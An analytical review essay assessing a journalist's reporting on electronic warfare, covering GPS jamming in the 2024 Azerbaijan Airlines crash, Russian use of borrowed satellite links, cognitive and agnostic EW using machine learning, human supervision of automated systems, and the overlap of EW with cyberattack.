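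A receiver in an airliner cannot show whether jamming is defensive, because a signal that protects a naval base may be identical to one meant to harass passengers. Timing would be better evidence. Jamming is probably defensive if it starts when drones approach and stops when they have gone. If it continues for months with no attack expected, it needs another explanation.

Russian jamming at Grozny, in southern Russia, was clearly defensive. Russia later acknowledged that it was jamming there against Ukrainian drones on 25 December 2024, when Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 arrived from Baku. The aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Two days later, Bartosiewicz and Górecki (2024) judged in *The Azerbaijani aircraft crash* that Russian air defences had probably damaged it by accident.

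In Armada International's *Someone had Blundered*, Withington reconstructs how this might have happened. The aircraft's crew reported losing GPS soon after entering Russian airspace at about 08:20. The aircraft then stopped sending its position, sent a wrong one for about three minutes, and stopped again. He thinks this pattern may reflect jamming followed by spoofing. Press reports blamed a Pantsir-S1, a short-range missile system. The missile crew may have seen an aircraft without valid position data and assumed it was hostile.

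Withington treats the aircraft's position broadcasts, known as ADS-B, as replies to radar, but aircraft send them automatically. A separate transponder function replies to radar and can still give the aircraft's identity and altitude without GPS, so jamming alone should not have hidden the airliner's identity. Withington also mentions a better explanation, that Russia's military identification system reportedly cannot read civilian replies at all. If so, the missile crew would have had the same difficulty without jamming.

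The jamming probably had a more direct effect, since without it the aircraft might have landed before it was seriously damaged. According to the preliminary findings of Kazakh investigators, reported by FlightGlobal, the loss of GPS prevented the crew from following the planned approach to Grozny. They tried twice to land by less precise methods in poor visibility, then turned back for Baku. The aircraft suffered serious damage only after that.

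Withington's strongest criticism is of the local air defence command, and it does not depend on the electronics. The crew had told air traffic controllers that they had lost GPS, and anyone with a simple aviation radio could have heard them. He asks why nobody in the command was listening, and why the crew's warning did not lead to an order restricting fire.

### Borrowed satellites

Russian forces were still using other people's communications years after the invasion began. Withington's Armada article "Talking to UFOs" covers their use of American military satellites. UFO stands for UHF Follow-On, the series that succeeded the FLTSATCOM satellites of 1979 to 1989, two of which still work. Hackaday's *The US Military's Unsecured UFO Satellites and Their Use By Russia* (2026) explains that the satellites relay whatever signals reach them, and that a hobbyist in North America could hear Russian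 military traffic through a radio receiver connected to the internet. The Russians get long range at no cost, but anyone can listen to their conversations, much as with the open HF traffic of March 2022.

In 2022 Withington found few signs that Russia was jamming satellite communications, and suggested that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, might be protected by its frequencies or encryption. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, has since written that Russia experimented with interference from the early days of the war and that the first recorded case was near Kharkiv in 2023, according to The Odessa Journal's *Serhiy 'Flash' Beskrestnov*. By then Starlink was central to Ukrainian operations, and Russian units later acquired terminals through unofficial channels.

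On 4 February 2026 SpaceX shut those terminals down at Ukraine's request. Ukrainian military intelligence told Kyiv Post (2026) that the loss had seriously disrupted Russian coordination, supply and drone operations. The agency has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Russian quoted in the same report complained that the domestic replacement could not handle a video stream.

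## Interviews and technical reporting on AI and cyberattack

Withington's writing on AI is harder to check than his accounts of the war in Ukraine because much of it concerns systems still in development, which he relies on specialists to describe. Readers can compare the Ukraine accounts with captured equipment and later research. His main article on AI appeared in the January–February 2021 issue of ADBR and applies the concept of cognitive EW (EW assisted by AI and machine learning) to all three branches of the field.

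### From threat library to learning receiver

Withington first describes the conventional method, in which an aircraft's radar warning receiver recognises a radar because a person has added a description of its signals to the receiver's threat library. A programmer could set the receiver to sound an alert at every signal in L-band (1.215 to 1.4 GHz), but satellite navigation systems, radios and other radars also transmit there, so the crew would hear alerts almost constantly. The programmer therefore narrows the instruction to particular waveforms, such as those of radars that track aircraft. Analysts must first collect and study the signals, and the receiver keeps applying the instruction until someone changes it.

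He then imagines a receiver with learning software, which starts with the same L-band instruction. Over several sorties, it registers that an X-band signal (8.5 to 10.68 GHz) sometimes follows an L-band one, and that the aircraft's jammer and countermeasures launcher activate whenever it does. This happens because a missile battery's search radar has found the aircraft and the battery's crew has switched on a fire-control radar. The receiver has no information about this cause, but it can still learn that the sequence means danger. On later flights, it could start the countermeasures itself, without alerting the pilot, and treat an L-band signal that no X-band signal follows as fairly harmless.

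The crew or a conventional library already triggers the jammer and the launcher, and the receiver learns only to copy that response, including any mistakes. It does not learn whether the jamming worked. The lesson about lone L-band signals is also risky, because a battery can keep its fire-control radar off until the last moment. Withington describes tracking by a search radar as a possible first step towards a missile launch.

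Karen Haigh, the textbook author whom Withington interviewed in 2025, sets a higher standard. In March 2026 she told From the Crows' Nest, the podcast of the Association of Old Crows, that a cognitive EW system must predict what will happen in the spectrum, choose actions that serve a goal, and learn from its own actions. It must do this with minimal supervision and fast enough to matter during the mission. She contrasted this with an airport weapons scanner, whose model is built from data on real passengers and weapons but stays fixed until the authorities certify a new one. By her definition, Withington's receiver would also have to check whether the jamming had stopped the radar from tracking the aircraft, and try something else if it had not. That is difficult because the crew cannot see the enemy's screen and can only infer some effects.

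Withington worries most about the data that learning systems are trained on. Armed forces spend much more time at peace than at war, so a system will have far more peacetime signals to learn from, which could distort its decisions. If the training records contain 10,000 harmless encounters with search radars and ten that led to an attack, a program that labels every encounter harmless will be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every attack. Engineers can give the rare cases more weight in training, but they cannot supply signals that nobody has intercepted, such as those from radar modes that armed forces reserve for wartime.

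In *Cognitive RF Systems*, a set of webinar slides, Haigh (2026) warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before a system has observed it more than once. She recommends combining data with what engineers already know about radar, and dividing the learning into two stages. Before the mission, engineers train a large neural network to pick out useful features of signals. During the mission, only a small, fast model that uses those features keeps learning, because the large network cannot learn from a single new example. This reduces the need for wartime data, but features learned before the mission may miss whatever makes a new signal unusual.

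### Agnostic electronic warfare

*Agnostic Electronic Warfare*, an undated EMSOpedia entry, takes the idea further. It credits Withington and Alessio Campana, an EW scientist, but does not show who wrote which passages.

Conventional EW depends on an electronic order of battle, a regularly updated record of the transmitters in an area, with their locations, frequencies and waveforms. Specialists compile it from signals intelligence and use it to program threat libraries. Agnostic EW would need only a very rough order of battle, or none. The system would immediately recognise a probable threat, respond or recommend a response to an operator, and then share the details with similar systems nearby. It would still need suitable algorithms and perhaps a basic library, but crews would not have to reload that library before every mission. Withington and Campana's most persuasive example is a war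 that starts with little warning, before anyone has collected much intelligence on the enemy's signals.

They call agnostic EW "still a theoretical proposition" and accept that engineers have yet to invent much of the technology. The design also has a problem, because their ideal system would choose responses that had worked before, and an unfamiliar radar has no record of past encounters. The system would have to rely on the radar's resemblance to known ones. A signal that stays on the aircraft and repeats its pulses rapidly probably comes from a radar that is tracking it, whoever built the radar. That may be enough to recognise danger, but choosing the best jamming is harder because it depends partly on how the radar processes its echoes, which a receiver cannot observe directly.

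The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* takes a more confident view. Its author, whose company works on cognitive EW, writes that the technology exists and does not need pre-loaded threat libraries. This is a supplier's account of systems that find and disrupt drones' radio links. Noise on the right frequency may break such a link, whereas a modern radar can be much harder to jam. Agnostic EW could therefore be practical against some drones but still theoretical against advanced air defences.

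### Automation and supervision

Withington wrote in 2021 that cognitive EW would not make human operators obsolete. He expected people to keep the dominant role but to move "on the loop", where they supervise a system and can intervene but don't approve each action. Sue Robertson, the director of EW Defence, told him that the technology was "an aid to human processing" in electronic support, but she thought machines might replace people in electronic attack.

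The article gives two reasons why they might: speed and workload. On speed, Withington cites Russian air defence missiles that may reach 7,400 km/h:

7,400 ÷ 3,600 = about 2.06 km per second

100 km ÷ 2.06 km per second = about 49 seconds

A real flight would take longer, because the missile has to accelerate and then slows after its motor burns out. A trained crew can start a prepared countermeasure in that time, though they may not be able to analyse an unfamiliar signal. At 20 km they would have about ten seconds. The case for automation is stronger against a radar that keeps changing its waveform, since Haigh gives the decision time in cognitive radio-frequency systems as milliseconds or less. The workload argument is that every task a machine takes over leaves the crew more attention for the rest.

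Withington suggests that letting a machine control an electronic attack may be less controversial than letting it control a lethal weapon. Jamming rarely injures anyone directly, and it ends when the transmitter is switched off. But the loss of satellite navigation near Grozny in 2024 shows that jamming can still put lives at risk, so an automated jammer would need limits on where, when and at what frequencies it could transmit.

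His other interviewee, Daniela Pistoia, was chief scientist at Elettronica, an Italian defence company. She expected armed forces to change their doctrine and training to allow for equipment that makes its own decisions, and said some service personnel had told her they feared losing control of it. Withington's example of countermeasures that start without alerting the pilot would do little to reassure them, because a pilot can hardly intervene in an action without knowing about it.

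### AI in command networks

By 2023 Withington was putting more emphasis on keeping operators informed. That spring he appeared on From the Crows' Nest to discuss JADC2, the US effort to link sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services. He said that cognitive radios and radars should alert their operators when the equipment changed its behaviour, and that the operators should understand why.

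He described JADC2 as an aspiration rather than a single programme. The army, navy and air force each had their own project, and the difficulty was getting these projects to exchange information, including with old aircraft such as the B-52. AI would help keep the volume of data manageable. In his example, soldiers place two ground radars near their position. Software in the radars ignores passing antelope but reports what looks like a convoy of trucks. The report must then be converted to a standard format so that anyone who needs it can use it. Other software in the network sorts these reports and sends them to the right people.

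Withington wanted users to understand why they had received a piece of data and why the AI had made its choice. He warned that troops who did not trust the system would bypass it. He recommended exercises like Red Flag, the US Air Force's demanding combat training, in which users would try to break the technology and then learn to repair it or manage without it. He also complained that publicity diagrams of military networks show lightning flashes linking ships, aircraft and satellites, but no red flashes where an enemy breaks the links.

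An explanation can only help the operator judge what the system reports. If the radar's software misclassifies the trucks as antelope, it sends no report, and the operator has nothing to question. An exercise can reveal this kind of error because the organisers know where the trucks were and can count how many the system missed. The harsh exercises Withington recommends, mainly as a way to manage risk, may therefore do more for human supervision than the explanations he demands.

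Withington called JADC2 "non-negotiable" and said that NATO countries would be at a major disadvantage without something similar. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, Noah Sylvia writes that AI and automation have mattered less to operational success in Ukraine than the integration of different systems and their data. This later experience supports Withington's emphasis on common standards and cooperation between services, but it fits less well with his expectation that AI would do much of the "heavy lifting".

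### Adoption and validation

Withington wrote in 2021 that the arrival of cognitive EW was "not a question of if, but when", and that debating whether to adopt it was largely pointless. The EMSOpedia entry uses almost the same words about agnostic EW and predicts that it will reach the battlefield "over the coming decades", a timetable so loose that the prediction is hard to prove wrong.

His own article gives several reasons for caution, most of them from Robertson. She told him that companies might claim impressive results, but that these often proved poorer than expected under detailed analysis, especially for receivers. She thought that too few EW experts were involved in development, and that people underestimated how hard it was to automate an expert's work. She also asked how designers would validate an autonomous system for every intended use. Withington expected progress in small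 steps, and thought armed forces would want proof that the technology was safe and reliable, particularly in combat, before they accepted it widely.

These cautions are compatible with his prediction if adoption means only that armed forces will buy EW equipment with some AI in it. There is good evidence that they will. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that the US Air Force updated its threat data too slowly, and that its systems would have to reprogram themselves within seconds or minutes to counter the most advanced threats. The European Commission's *Factsheet Electronic Warfare* (2025) lists €45 million for AI-WASP, an "adaptive swarm" project, among EW work due to produce results between 2025 and 2028.

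But the need for a faster system does not guarantee that AI will provide a reliable one. Vedula and colleagues saw a continuing role for the air force's existing process even as the service moved towards cognitive EW. Four years after Withington's article, Justin Bronk's *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (RUSI, 2025) described British specialists' expertise in signals analysis and mission-data programming as vital and scarce, and called for the rapid adoption of AI tools to maintain it.

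Robertson's question about validation is especially difficult for a system that keeps learning in service, because its model may have changed since the tests. Haigh argues that testers must assess the learning process as well as the model it has produced so far. They should measure how quickly the system learns from a new example, how it copes with surprises and how well it judges its own confidence. One method is to leave some known signals out of the training data and see what the system does when it meets them. On the podcast she spoke of trying all subsets of the known data, but the number of subsets doubles with every type of signal:

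10 types: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets

20 types: 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets

Testers with a large library would have to choose a sample. Haigh also recommends a creative team of opponents who invent situations that might defeat the system. She accepts that none of this can guarantee perfection, and points out that human operators cannot guarantee it either.

Even so, she told From the Crows' Nest that the biggest barriers "have nothing to do with the technology". She blamed acquisition and contracting, and said that American EW data tends to stay with the type of aircraft or ship that collected it. Permission to share is often harder to get than the technical means. NATO has a standard for exchanging observations of signals in real time, but most people she talks to in the United States have never heard of it. These limits on sharing are a serious obstacle to agnostic EW, which relies on systems learning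 from one another's encounters.

JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a summary of the interview from the association's journal, focuses on these institutional problems. It omits a technical problem Haigh mentioned near the end of the interview, that developers are doing much less work on decision-making than on interpreting signals. In Withington's 2021 example, that would mean more progress on recognising the dangerous sequence than on choosing a response.

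### Electronic warfare and cyberattack

In his September 2025 supplement, Withington asks whether EW and cyber warfare should converge, coalesce or merely coexist. He prefers "convergence". The two disciplines increasingly support each other, and they overlap when an attacker uses a radio signal to deliver malicious software. But they work in different ways, and he does not think they are merging into one.

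Many of the obstacles he reports are organisational. Silver Andre, who runs CR14, an Estonian cyber training range, told him that a cyber operation may need high-level legal and political approval, while tactical commanders may have authority to use EW. The two kinds of unit may also report to different headquarters and work at different levels of secrecy. Suzanne Button, of the software company Elastic, said that cyber battles typically last seconds or minutes. An opportunity could pass before approval arrives. The law is also not always clear on when such an attack counts as a use of force or who must authorise it. Withington welcomes Britain's plan for a joint cyber and electromagnetic command but thinks NATO countries have more to do.

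The supplement covers AI only briefly. Withington reports Andre's opinion that AI could help systems respond to changes in the spectrum or in a target's behaviour.

Withington claims that malware sent by radio could be the biggest development in EW since radar. He adds that such tactics have already been used in recent wars, but his examples provide limited support. He cites a conversation with an unnamed American intelligence expert as evidence for an alleged Israeli cyberattack on Syrian air defences in 2007. He calls the evidence that Russian malware reached Ukrainian gunners' devices by radio "anecdotal". He also quotes an estimate that Ukraine lost 15 to 20 per cent of its pre-war artillery, but the estimate does not separate losses due to the malware from any others.

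Withington writes that the absence of Israeli or American crewed aircraft losses in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran "speaks volumes", but he acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed the use of radio-delivered malware. Bombing, jamming and stealth could also explain the lack of losses. Andre was more cautious and thought it might be some time before forces routinely used combined cyber and EW effects.

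Withington returned to the subject in Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones*, published on 1 September 2026. He said hijacking a drone or missile was extremely difficult because its software is so complex. He called AI a "buzz phrase" but said it was relevant because it could save many hours of human work on that software. Any advantage might be brief, since the drone's owner could soon close the gap.

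His historical example is Iran's claim to have captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011. As he tells it, the Iranians manipulated the aircraft's GPS reception until it landed where they wanted. This method is close to ordinary spoofing and does not involve AI. It shows that an attacker may be able to redirect a drone without controlling all its software.

### Advertisers and clients

The 2025 supplement carries advertisements from CRFS, Rohde & Schwarz, Infozahyst, ERA and Novator, which all sell equipment or software for detecting and analysing radio signals. Several were exhibiting at the Tartu event, and ERA hosts a copy of the supplement on its website. One ERA advertisement is for software that builds the reference databases used to identify transmitters, so these conventional libraries still had a market in 2025. Withington has also presented an Armada podcast on defence against small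 drones, joined by a sales director and a product manager from L3Harris, which sells military electronics.

RUSI and the NATO Defense College do not name Withington's consultancy clients, so readers cannot check whether he has worked for a company whose products or market he discusses. This gap in disclosure is not evidence that a client or advertiser has influenced his writing. None of the three people he interviewed for the supplement works for one of its advertisers, and he discusses the obstacles facing the technology at length. His ADBR article includes Robertson's blunt criticism of industry claims, which a purely promotional piece would probably have left out.

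Commercial ties may have more effect on which subjects the trade press covers and whom it interviews. Companies have engineers and sales staff who are willing to talk, while armed forces often keep their test results secret. Pistoia's employer sold EW systems, and Haigh works as a consultant and teaches courses on cognitive EW. Such people can explain how a system is supposed to work, and readers can often check their reasoning. But readers need independent test results to check claims about how well the system performs.
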